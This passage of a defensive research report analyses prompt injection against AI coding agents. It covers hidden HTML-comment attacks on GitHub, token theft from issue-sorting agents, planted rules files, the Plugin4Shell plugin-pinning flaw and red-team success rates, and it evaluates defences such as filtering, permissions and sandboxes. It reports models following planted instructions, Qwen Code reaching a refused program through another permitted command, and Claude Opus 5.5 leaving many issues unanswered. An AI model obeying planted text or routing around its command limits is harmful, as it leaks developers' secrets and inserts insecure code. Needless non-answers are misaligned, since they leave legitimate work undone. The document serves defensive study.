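Each model received a short prompt that gave it the role of the intended victim, such as an agent that labels new issues. It could request four mock tools for running commands, reading files, adding labels and posting comments. The researchers recorded each request but carried out none. They gave every model each item twice, once complete and once without its HTML comments, for a total of 430 runs. They counted a model as following an attack only if it requested the attacker's action with the complete text but not with the comments removed.

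These are the results for the 43 complete items:

| Model | Followed the attack | Gave no answer | Pointed out the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed 19% of the attacks, seven fully and one in part. All eight failures were among the 32 attacks outside the eleven identical issues, a rate of 25%. It followed four of the eight attempts to dictate a verdict and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. Seven of the eight failures came when it was acting as an agent that sorts new issues. This weakness is realistic because a project that runs an agent on every new issue has good reason to choose a cheap, fast model.

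The other models had no failures on the 43 items, which is encouraging. But with one response per item, that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%, and an attacker can try more than once. Claude Opus 5.5 also gave no answer to about half of the items, which stops the attack but leaves the issue unsorted. It sometimes gave no answer even after the researchers had removed the hidden text.

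No model followed an attack once the comments were removed. This was almost certain in advance, since the comments contained the attacks and the scoring rule excluded anything a model did without them. The result does confirm that such a filter, which GitHub applies to text for its Copilot cloud agent, would have blocked every attack in this collection. The filter would also have removed the projects' own markers, and it would not stop instructions written in visible text.

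Because the tools were mocks, the models never saw the result of a command, and the researchers judged multi-step attacks by the first step alone. An agent that starts by looking harmlessly around a project might go on to carry out the attack, or might notice that something is wrong. The prompts only approximated those of the real projects, whose software may add or remove protections. The test also produced no finished code, so it could not show whether an agent would have built the concealed advantage into the Discord game and presented it as an ordinary feature.

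### Comparison with the open web

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for prompt injection, about half of an October 2025 snapshot by Common Crawl, a public archive of websites. They confirmed 12,075 cases there, and using two search services that scan internet servers brought the total to 15,387.

Nakibly and Babo put the web's rate at roughly 13 per million pages, close to the 16 per million they found on GitHub. But the 13 includes cases from the two search services, whose pages are not among the 1.2 billion counted. Common Crawl alone gives about ten per million. The methods also differ, since one team searched for known phrases, visible or hidden, and the other searched for hidden text with any wording. The two rates are probably of the same order of magnitude, but they can't be compared more precisely.

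More than half of the cases on the web were attempts to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce gibberish. Many site owners wanted to stop AI companies from reusing their content, or to detect automated visitors. Khodayari and colleagues found only 13 attempts to obtain secrets or other confidential data, whereas this was the most common aim of the attacks on GitHub. The difference makes sense because an agent that summarises a web page may hold nothing worth stealing, while one in a build system often has access tokens.

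They also ran 13 models on 100 of the injections, asking each model to summarise the page. Small models followed the injection in 8% of runs when they received the page as plain text. Across all models, the rate was 3.9% with plain text and 1.1% with the page's HTML, which shows that the text was hidden. Some of that drop is misleading, since about a fifth of the HTML runs failed with errors, mainly because the pages were too long.

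Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes another search of Common Crawl that found pranks, advertising, attempts to deter AI agents, and a few crude malicious cases. The malicious cases increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the rise could be a handful of pages or several hundred.

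## What a threat model accepts when it admits unreviewed inputs

A coding assistant that read no outside text would be safe from anything a stranger planted there, but it could not work from a user's bug report or use a library newer than its training data. Letting the assistant read such text gives the people who wrote it some influence over the result. A threat model, which defines what a project protects, from whom, and which risks it accepts, should therefore cover each channel of outside text and how the assistant may use it. Teams that never write this down accept whatever their assistant's default settings allow.

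### Four policies for outside text

A team can let the assistant read a channel freely, read it only after a person has reviewed it, read it with fewer permissions, or not read it at all.

| Policy | Benefit | Cost | Remaining risk | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | The assistant can use any source immediately | None at first | Altered code and altered actions, with all the agent's permissions | Somebody targets the project and the model follows the text |
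| Accept after review | The assistant gets useful text that a person has checked | Reviewers' time, and delay | Text that the reviewer misjudged | The reviewer cannot see all of the text, or the agent later loads a different version |
| Accept with reduced powers | The agent reads everything but can do less damage | Some tasks fail or need a person to finish them | Insecure code, and misuse of the remaining powers | The attack needs only a power that the agent still has |
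| Refuse | Nobody can use the channel | The assistant cannot do work that depends on it | Flaws already in the project, and the model's own mistakes | The text arrives by another route |

Accepting everything is reasonable for a quick experiment on a computer that holds nothing valuable. It assumes that attackers will take no interest or that the model will ignore their instructions. Both assumptions are usually safe, since attacks were rare in the GitHub census and most models seldom followed them. They are much less safe for a well-known project that runs a small, cheap model on every new issue.

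Review suits text that changes rarely and stays in use for a long time, such as a rules file. It is impractical for error messages and search results, which arrive mid-task. It also depends on the reviewer seeing the whole text, which Pillar Security's hidden characters prevented, and recognising what is wrong with it. In malicious rules files they wrote, Santos de Moura and colleagues argued that internal code should trust data from its callers because another component has already checked it, and a reviewer could easily agree. The researchers recommend reviewing rules files as carefully as code and running security tests on what the agent writes.

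Nakibly and Babo recommend reducing the powers of agents that read issues. An agent that sorts issues has to read and label them, but it doesn't need a token that can change code or merge pull requests. Removing such tokens would limit the damage from the theft of secrets, the most common kind of attack in their census. It would do little against a forged verdict, because an agent that applies the attacker's labels is using a power it needs for its job. Nakibly and Babo therefore add that a model's verdict should never be enough by itself to open a security gate.

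A coding agent must be able to write code, so limiting its permissions protects much better against alterations to its other actions than against alterations to the code it writes.

Refusing an input channel stops attacks through it, as long as people comply. A developer whose assistant cannot open the bug tracker may paste the report into the request, including any hidden parts. Refusing the channel also does not prevent problems that need no attacker, such as an agent copying insecure code from a neighbouring file.

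A project can combine these policies. The maintainers of a public library might review every change to the rules file, let an agent with few permissions read issues, and refuse skills from public registries. That seems like a better starting point than one policy for everything, because a rules file affects every session while an issue usually affects only one.

### Plugin4Shell and reviewing once

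Review also assumes that the agent loads the version the reviewer approved. AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, describes a flaw that broke this assumption in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI.

All four agents install plugins, or add-ons, from online marketplaces. To stop a plugin's author from changing the code after a review, a marketplace can record the approved version's *commit hash*, a 40-character string that identifies one exact snapshot of the code. Tying the plugin to that snapshot is called pinning. If *h* is the recorded hash and *x* is the code the agent has just downloaded, the agent should install *x* only if

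hash(*x*) = *h*

The agents requested the pinned snapshot but never made this comparison. Anyone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore supply different code, and the agent would install it while reporting the approved version. The code then ran with the developer's permissions. AIR Security writes that "doing the right thing does not protect you," since a company could have reviewed the plugin thoroughly, pinned it correctly and still installed code it had never reviewed.

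The attacker did need control of the plugin's repository, either by owning the plugin or by taking the repository over. This is a real hurdle but not a high one, since AIR Security had earlier reported takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills already in use. The company also describes the attack as needing no action from the victim. Sakis (2026) writes in *Plugin4Shell* that this requires automatic updates to be on.

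AIR Security sells a competing marketplace, and its figure of millions of agents counts those with the flaw, not those attacked. But the flaw is not in doubt. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, reported on 21 September that Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot, and Google did not plan one for Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. The fix is one line of code that checks the downloaded version against the pin and stops if they differ.

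This was a conventional software flaw, so a vendor can remove it completely. Web pages and MCP servers have no fixed version to check, and Red Hat (2026) points out that changes to what a server returns go unreviewed. A team that depends on a particular document could save a copy in the project, review it and have the assistant read only that copy, though somebody would have to keep it up to date.

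### Who is responsible for the review

GitHub and Cursor responded to Pillar's report by pointing to users' responsibility, and other vendors take a similar position in their documentation. In August 2026, Anthropic told Claude Code users that they were responsible for checking proposed code and commands before approving them, and that it does not audit the security of any MCP server, including those in its own directory. A start-up notice reproduced in *Claude Code Security Warning* advises people to use the product only with code they trust. That advice is hard to follow for anyone who uses an agent to find out what an unfamiliar project does.

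OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) addresses organisations rather than individual developers. It makes their security teams responsible for verifying whom an agent acts for and for keeping its tasks within permitted limits.

Vendors also limit what they promise about rules files. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration", and advises anyone who wants to block an action to use a hook, a check that runs outside the model. This description is accurate, and it is a useful warning to people who rely on a rule such as "never touch the production database". Malicious rules files are still a risk, because although the model may ignore planted instructions, the agents that Liu and colleagues tested often followed them.

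Google took a different approach with Antigravity, its AI code editor. Willison noted in November 2025 that the rules of Google's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws, listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection of Antigravity's browser agent as "known issues". Google was working on fixes, so it treated the problem as its own. But researchers could not expect a reward for finding another example, so they had less reason to look.

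Researchers object that users cannot review what they cannot see. Hidden text is one example. Another, from Anthropic's documentation in late November 2026, is an MCP server that isn't on the project's list. Plugins and personal settings can add servers, so a developer who reads the list may still not know every server that a session will load.

The prompts that ask whether to trust a folder have a similar weakness. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* examined them in the command-line versions of Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and Copilot. In all four, accepting the prompt let the project start its own MCP servers, which are programs that run on the developer's machine. The default answer was yes, so pressing Enter was enough. Claude Code's prompt didn't mention MCP servers. According to its November documentation, Claude Code now has a separate approval prompt for a project's servers, although some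 kinds of session skip it.

Anthropic's documentation describes two further limits of the trust prompt. Claude Code saves the answer for each folder, so it presumably doesn't ask again when a colleague changes a file there next month. In August, it also skipped the prompt when it ran non-interactively. That is understandable, since nobody is there to answer, but the agents that process strangers' issues on build systems run this way.

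The vendors' case is strongest on matters only the user knows, such as where a project came from and which access keys are on the computer. It is weak where the user can neither detect nor fix the problem. Even a careful developer could not have added the missing check in Plugin4Shell. GitHub later added a warning about hidden characters, which suggests GitHub could have helped users from the start.

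Willison reaches a bleaker conclusion in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He tells users that they have to avoid dangerous combinations of tools themselves because vendors "are not going to save us." He doubts that vendors can protect users, whatever responsibility they may have to do so.

### Approval fatigue

Asking a person to approve each risky step only helps if the person reads the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who see many requests stop paying attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Resilient Cyber used an earlier figure of 93% to argue that human approval does not work as a control.

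Approval and rejection rates are weak evidence of how carefully users check for security risks. If only one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands, but people reject plans for many reasons, most of them unrelated to security.

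A study commissioned by Anthropic gives much better evidence. In it, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

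In the same study, *auto mode*, in which a separate model reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%. In these tests, adding a person's approval to the automatic check would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own computers, and may have taken less care. But the commands were clearly dangerous, while the harmful steps in the fake Sentry report and the 0DIN demonstration looked like ordinary fixes and would probably have been harder to spot. The true rate for working developers could be higher or lower than 13.6%,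 but it would have to be several times higher for approval to be a dependable defence.

Many users have turned off some or all permission prompts. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, often one broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. For outside text, these settings are close to a policy of accepting everything, whatever the company wrote in its threat model.

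These figures all concern commands. Approval protects even less against altered code, because developers have good reason to let an agent edit files, and one of Claude Code's modes approves such edits automatically.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Because approval is unreliable, some researchers have looked for combinations of abilities that an agent should not have. Willison's "lethal trifecta", from June 2025, consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect confidential data and send it out, and removing any one of the three prevents this.

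Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, builds on this idea. As Willison, in *New prompt injection papers*, quotes it, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can have access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

According to the summary in Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, if a task needs all three, the agent should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. The rule differs from the trifecta mainly by adding "change state", which extends it from leaks to actions such as deleting files.

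Both rules work well for stolen data. They work much less well for insecure code, as five cases from earlier in the report illustrate:

| Case | Does the attack need the whole trifecta? | Does it need A, B and C? |
|---|---|---|
| A pull request makes an assistant post confidential wiki pages (Azure DevOps) | Yes | Yes |
| An issue makes a sorting agent leak an access token (Gemini CLI) | Yes | Yes |
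| A player's request puts a secret reward into a game (the Discord bot) | No | No, only A and C |
| A planted example leads an assistant to suggest an unsafe function | No | No, A alone may be enough |
| An insecure preference in long-term memory affects later code | No | No, and there need not be an attacker |

Willison framed his rule around data theft, so it was never meant to cover the last three. Meta's rule has a broader aim, so its gap matters more. An agent working on a public project, with no secrets and no private code, can read a stranger's issue and edit the source. Because it has only A and C, the rule allows it to work unsupervised, even though it could write a backdoor that reaches everyone who installs the software.

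Willison noticed the general problem soon after praising the rule. Meta's diagram labelled the combination of A and C "safe", and he objected in an update that an agent could still do harm by changing things, even without access to anything private. Meta accepted the criticism and reworded the diagram, describing the rule as a minimum that prevents the most severe outcomes. Its original post had cautioned that the rule was not "a finish line", a phrase that Evoke Security (2025) quotes while criticising the rule's logic.

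A company could apply the rule more strictly by counting its private source code as sensitive data. Almost every coding agent that reads outside text would then have all three properties and need supervision. But supervision may mean approving actions one at a time, and 86% of Anthropic's testers failed to stop a clearly dangerous command when they had that control.

The words "within a session" leave another gap. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) asks whether changing state includes an agent's internal state, such as notes it keeps for later. Suppose an agent with no access to secrets reads a malicious issue on Monday and copies part of it into the project's documentation. On Tuesday, a second agent with access to secrets and the network reads the documentation, which the team regards as trusted. Each session appears to have only two of the properties, but together they have all three.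 To prevent this, the team would have to keep treating the text as untrusted after the first agent copies it.

The same approach would let a threat model cover insecure code. If an agent has read outside text during a task, the team can treat the code it wrote as untrusted too, until someone has tested it for security. Neither rule requires this, because both concern what the agent can reach and do, not the quality of its output.

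### How many successful attacks a project should expect

Choosing among the four policies requires some idea of how likely an attack is. The census and the replay allow a rough estimate for a project that lets an agent read 10,000 issues from outsiders.

The census found about one attack in every 3.3 million items, and GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest of the five models in the replay, followed 8 of the 43 attacks:

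expected attacks = 10,000 ÷ 3,300,000 ≈ 0.003

expected successes = 0.003 × 8/43 ≈ 0.0006

If about 1,800 such projects each processed 10,000 issues, they would produce one successful attack on average. The other four models followed none of the attacks, so their estimate is zero, or about 0.0002 if their true failure rate were as high as 7%.

These reassuring numbers are an average over all of GitHub, but attackers do not choose projects at random. Google's Gemini CLI project received four of the 43 attacks, one in March 2026, two on the same day in July and one in August. All four named tools or output fields that the project's agent used.

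A project's own rate can be estimated from its issue numbers, because GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in a single sequence. The August attack on Gemini CLI was number 28,901, so the project had received at most about that many items in its history. At the average rate, these would have included about 0.009 attacks. The actual number was more than 400 times higher. For 10,000 issues at the project's own rate, the calculation becomes:

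expected attacks = 10,000 × 4 ÷ 28,901 ≈ 1.4

expected successes = 1.4 × 8/43 ≈ 0.26

This corresponds to a chance of a little under one in four that at least one attack succeeds, assuming that attacks occur independently.

Four attacks are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and picking the project with the most attacks exaggerates the contrast. Even a quarter of the estimated rate would still be about 100 times the average. Gemini CLI is also not an isolated case, since Microsoft's agent-framework had a higher rate, with three attacks by item number 7,177.

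The 8 in 43 figure is the less certain part of the calculation. It comes from one small OpenAI model. Google's project presumably runs a Google model, which might do better or worse, and Nakibly and Babo tested no Google models. Repeated attempts and attacks in visible text would also add to the risk. The average is therefore a poor guide for any project that somebody has a reason to target.

The two estimates support different policies. Suppose a person takes one minute to check an issue for planted text, or 167 hours for 10,000 issues, and catches every attack. For the average project with the weakest model, checking would be worthwhile only if one successful attack did damage worth roughly 300,000 hours of work. For a project attacked as often as Gemini CLI, the break-even point is about 650 hours. A stolen token that let an attacker publish malicious updates to every user could easily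 do more damage than that.

Removing a token that the agent doesn't need might be a one-time, ten-minute task. If it stopped the attack, it would be worthwhile for the average project once the harm from a single success exceeded about 300 hours of work. For Gemini CLI, the threshold would be well under one hour.

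## Limiting what untrusted text can do

Removing an unneeded access token limits the damage if a model follows planted text. Other defences act earlier, by keeping the text away from the model or making the model less likely to obey it.

The table lists the main defences in the order in which a piece of outside text meets them.

| Defence | Effect on harmful actions | Effect on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
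| Removing hidden text | Prevents those that depend on hidden instructions | The same |
| Filtering by author | Prevents those that outsiders' text would cause | The same, but flaws in the project's own code remain |
| Reviewing rules files | Prevents those that the reviewer recognises | The same |
| Marking untrusted text, and training models to rank instructions | Makes them less likely | Little or none if the text contains no instruction, as with a vulnerable example |
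| Permissions, sandboxes and network limits | Prevents those that the limits cover | None |
| Planning without untrusted data | Stops untrusted text from choosing the actions | None, but it can record which code the text influenced |

### Removing hidden text and filtering by author

The simplest filter deletes HTML comments before the model receives an issue. It would have stopped all 43 attacks in the GitHub census, and it needs very little computing power. Nakibly and Babo's detector processed about 4,300 items a second on one laptop-class machine without using a language model.

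Besides using comments, an author can hide text with styling, such as by giving it the same colour as the page. github.com removes such styling, but package registries, documentation sites and previews in code editors may apply it. A passage in a README can therefore be visible on github.com but hidden in a developer's editor preview.

Deleting everything invisible can damage legitimate text. Persian spelling and some emoji need invisible characters. A bug report about a web page may include a code sample with HTML comments. GitHub displays those comments in full, so a filter has to skip code samples, as the researchers' detector did.

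Filtering out hidden comments would most hurt projects whose agents use them to coordinate. If the filter applied only to what the model reads, scripts that read these comments would still work. But agents would no longer see which issues other agents had claimed, so two of them might start work on the same one. They would also miss the requests, hidden in some templates, for agents to identify themselves.

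Filtering by author avoids most of this. GitHub records each author's relationship to a project, so a filter can keep hidden text in posts by members and the project's own bots and delete it from everyone else's. This would preserve nearly all the coordination markers. The filter must rely on GitHub's record, not on a name inside the marker, which anyone can type.

Filtering text by author also has gaps. One account posted eleven of the 43 attacks, all in projects it owned, so an agent that trusted each project's members would have read all eleven. An attacker may take over a member's account, and a bot may copy a stranger's words into its own post. When a developer asks an agent to try an unfamiliar library, a filter that trusts project members would admit text from the library's maintainers, who are outsiders to the developer.

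Neither filter removes visible text written by strangers, and an agent that sorts their issues needs to read that text. A project can still decide whose posts may start an agent. If a maintainer has to approve each issue before the agent runs, a stranger cannot start it alone, but new issues have to wait for approval. The agent should read the version that the maintainer approved, since the author may edit the issue afterwards.

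Rules files need a different approach, because the assistant should follow them. A project can require a named maintainer to approve every change to AGENTS.md and similar files after viewing it in a tool that displays invisible characters. An agent that reviews a pull request should load the rules already in the project, because a contributor could rewrite the reviewer's instructions in the pull request itself.

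### Marking untrusted text and ranking instructions

Some outside text will always pass these filters, and marking it can help the model determine how much authority to give that text. Spotlighting, which Microsoft applied to some Azure DevOps data, puts markers around an untrusted passage, inserts a special character throughout it, or encodes it. The prompt then includes an instruction not to obey text marked this way.

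In 2024, researchers began training models to respect such boundaries. OpenAI's *instruction hierarchy* ranks the system prompt above the user's request, and tool output lowest. Training on conflicting instructions teaches the model to follow the higher-ranked one.

StruQ, another method from that year, reserves special markers for an instruction field and a data field. Ordinary software removes those markers from incoming data so that an attacker cannot imitate them. Some training examples have instructions planted in the data, and the correct answers ignore those instructions. SecAlign trains the model on prompts that contain an attack, each paired with one answer that does the user's task and one that obeys the attacker. The training makes the model more likely to produce the first answer.

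*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) reviews earlier research and reports that attacks against StruQ succeeded less than 2% of the time and that SecAlign reduced the attack success rate from 96% to 2%. These results are now mainly of historical interest because they came from small models answering single prompts, not from agents working through long tasks. The review gives 84% as the success rate for data theft in Liu and colleagues' tests of Cursor and Copilot, but that was the highest rate for all kinds of instruction combined.

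Ranking instructions cannot fully protect generated code, because surrounding code can mislead a model without containing any instructions. Examples include a vulnerable sample in a library and a variable name that suggests an unsafe method. Developers want the assistant to learn from surrounding code, so a model that ranked every instruction perfectly could still copy a flaw.

Companies that cannot retrain a model can add security rules to its system prompt. *SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generated such rules from known attacks and recorded failures, and tested them with six models. One general set of rules reduced the rate of harmful execution from 67.4% to 43.6%. The average severity of the malware that agents wrote fell from 3.37 to 0.58 on a ten-point scale. Agents refused only 0.14% of 731 ordinary programming tasks on safety grounds.

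Rules written for a single known type of attack worked much better, cutting harmful execution to 14.5%. A general prompt of the same length has less room for detail on each type. But the harmful instruction in these tests was the request itself, not text in a project file, so the tests do not measure resistance to indirect injection. They also covered malware rather than vulnerable code, such as a login function with a missing check.

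### Resistance in the 2026 system cards

AI companies publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model for safety before release. The most detailed recent figures for coding are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September. The figures depend heavily on how many attempts attackers get and how well they have prepared.

The security company Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 with 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. With 15 attempts at a coding scenario, an attacker had a 0.3% chance of success. Across coding, other tool use and control of a computer's screen, the chance was 1.0%. It was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others.

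These attacks were fixed in advance, and a model that resists known attacks may fail against new ones. Gray Swan therefore also used Shade, an automated attacker that improves with practice. It trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each of those scenarios against newer ones. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks.

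The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before answering. The number in brackets is how many of the 40 scenarios had at least one success. *Probes* are an extra safeguard that checks tool output for planted instructions before the model acts on it.

| Model | Original attacker, no probes | Original attacker, probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, probes |
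|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 2.05% (18) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 0.39% (11) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 0.09% (5) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

The probes helped every model, but with 200 attempts the stronger attacker still succeeded in at least 35 of the 40 scenarios. The successes were also unevenly spread. With probes, the original attacker succeeded in 2.05% of attempts against Fable 5.1. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the share of scenarios with at least one success would be

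1 − (1 − 0.0205)²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

The actual share was 18 in 40, or 45%, so some scenarios were much easier to attack than others. A team whose set-up resembles one of the easier scenarios would face a much higher risk than the average.

Most of the answers in Fable 5.1's tests came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Fable 5.1's safeguards against misuse for hacking send suspicious requests to it. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests in the original test and about 64% in the stronger one, and every successful attack in both tests was against Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests in the stronger test and followed none of the attacks. That is a good result, but it may overstate the model's resistance if the safeguards had already diverted the most forceful attacks.

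Anthropic describes the stronger test as highly permissive, since real attackers usually don't know how a product is set up and risk discovery if they keep trying. These obstacles protect public software projects less, because anyone can read their workflow files, and an attacker can copy the set-up and practise in private.

Such figures can go out of date quickly. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards. By September, a better-trained attacker could succeed against newer models in nearly every scenario. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a further model on 9 November, and the September rates may not apply to it.

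OpenAI's figures cover a mixture of emails, web pages, files, code repositories and tool output. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Luna did slightly better than Terra on this average but worse in the replay of the GitHub attacks, so an average from a vendor's tests is a poor guide to which model will resist a particular kind of attack.

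OpenAI describes its newer GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than Sol, but a model that resists jailbreaks may still follow planted text. According to VentureBeat, Google's card for Gemini 3 reports relative improvements instead of success rates, so Gray Swan's figure for Gemini 3.7 Flash is more informative.

None of these rates measures how often planted text leads to insecure code. The attacks in Gray Swan's competition are meant to trigger actions such as stealing or destroying data.

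### Permissions and secrets in automated jobs

Since no model resists every attempt, the software around it has to limit what a misled agent can do. The most exposed agents run on build systems and process issues written by outsiders, often in jobs that also hold secrets. Keeping secrets out of those jobs is much safer than relying on GitHub to mask them automatically in build logs, because the July attack on Gemini CLI included a way around the masking.

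A project that uses a model to label issues can limit the effect of planted text by splitting the work into two jobs. The first job runs the model on the issue and outputs a label, with no secrets and no permission to change anything. The second job, which doesn't use a model, checks that the label is on a fixed list and uses a token to apply it. Planted text can still cause the wrong label, but the model has no access to the token.

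A coding agent can work the same way, proposing a change that a separate job submits. Because the output is code, the separate job has no fixed list to check it against. The token stays safe, but an insecure function passes from one job to the other unchanged.

### What HarnessSecurity-Bench found

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such limits work in six coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot, Qwen Code and gptme. The researchers wrote or adapted 23 programming tasks and added misleading material to sources such as documentation, comments, rules files and tool descriptions. The material presented harmful steps, such as deleting a database table or uploading a token, as a normal part of the work.

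The researchers ran each task ten times with a control on and ten times with it off, where the product allowed both. Every agent used the same model, GLM-5.2. Programs then checked files, databases and servers to see which of the developer's requirements the agent had met and which of the attacker's aims it had achieved. The rates in the table are shares of these checks, not of whole runs.

| Control | Attacker's aims achieved, off → on | Developer's requirements met, off → on |
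|---|---|---|
| Blocking the network | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| List of permitted commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Limits on which files the agent may use | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Limits on connected tools | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Treating the project as untrusted | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
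| Filter for planted instructions (gptme only) | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

Each control had its own tasks and attacks, so the rows do not rank the controls against each other.

Blocking the network stopped nearly every attack that depended on it, but it also prevented a lot of legitimate work. Of the 162 requirements that agents no longer met, 161 involved a network connection. The block barely affected work on local code, where agents passed 436 of 480 checks, compared with 437 before. In one task, the agent had to install packages, and the installation also sent data to the attacker, so blocking the network prevented both.

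The list of forbidden commands looks like the best tradeoff, since agents also met slightly more of the developer's requirements with it. Some attacks had made the agents' reports invalid by putting secret keys in them, and blocking those attacks kept the reports valid. But the list only blocks commands that somebody thought to forbid. The researchers used the same attacks with and without the list, whereas an attacker who knew about it could choose a different command.

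Lists of permitted commands had a similar weakness. In one run, Qwen Code refused to start the attacker's program, but the agent then reached the same program through another command on the list. It also finished the developer's task, so the result would have looked normal.

The averages combine very different results from different products. Limits on files cut the attacker's success rate from 100% to zero in Codex and from 90% to zero in gptme, but left it at 97.5% in Claude Code. A team cannot assume that a setting that works in one product will work in another, even if it has the same name.

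When developers mark a project as untrusted, the coding agent restricts the settings, instructions and programs that the project supplies. Gemini CLI would not start in such a project, which accounts for the entire drop in requirements met. The other four agents that offered the setting still met every requirement, while the attacker's success rate fell from 75.8% to 50.4%.

The filter for planted instructions stopped only two of 16 successful attack checks. It looks for wording typical of prompt injection, but the planted text in these tasks read like ordinary project advice.

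The researchers also tested automatic approval, which skips permission prompts. It raised the share of requirements met from 77.1% to 95.4% and the attacker's success rate from 29.2% to 95.6%. With automatic approval off, another language model answered the prompts, so the 29.2% rate does not measure how well human reviewers would do. Even with the model reviewing prompts, the attacker's success rate in Codex was 81.7%.

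All the rates come from one model, and a more resistant model might have followed fewer of the attacks. Many users would also have lacked these protections. Across 40 products, Zhu and colleagues confirmed 205 cases in which a product offered one of ten kinds of mechanism. In 109 of those cases, the user had to turn it on. Maloyan and Namiot conclude from earlier studies that defences generally weaken when attackers can test against them and adapt.

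### How the limits combine in Codex

Codex combines several of these defences. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes a model specifically trained to resist prompt injection, running in a sandbox with configurable network access. Zhu and colleagues document settings for the command-line version that show what happens when the training fails.

Suppose a developer opens an unfamiliar project and asks Codex to fix a bug. The bug report contains two planted instructions, one to send an access key to a server and one to omit a safety check from the repaired function. The developer has marked the project as untrusted, so Codex restricts the settings and instructions that came with it. The bug report still reaches the model because it describes the task.

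If the model follows the instruction about the key, the agent first has to find one. It may well succeed, because the sandbox's "workspace-write" setting stops it from changing files outside the project but still lets it read most of the disk.

The agent then tries to send the key out, but the connection fails because network access is off. Under the "on-request" approval policy, the agent can ask the developer to allow the connection, and a tired developer may agree. Under "never", it cannot ask, so the connection stays blocked. With the sandbox on, "never" is therefore the stricter policy here, even though it prompts less. Without the sandbox, it would let the agent send the key without asking.

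A connected tool may also let the agent reach outside its restricted environment. Codex can limit the agent to approved tools and ask the user before using them. In the benchmark, these limits cut the attacker's success in Codex from 100% to 48.3%. Much of the risk remained because some approved tools could also do damage.

None of these obstacles stops the instruction to leave out the safety check. The function belongs to the project, the developer asked the agent to change it, and the sandbox allows the agent to write there. If the model follows the instruction, the key is still safe, but the repaired function lacks the safety check.

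Even without planted text, a sandboxed agent can write insecure code. The security company Endor Labs tested Codex with GPT-6 Astra on real-world programming tasks (Compagna, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*). The agent passed the functional tests in 82.1% of tasks and the security tests in 34.1%, so in at least 48% of tasks its code worked but failed the security tests. Endor Labs sells security products, but its result is consistent with the low rates in the benchmark of 150 real vulnerabilities.

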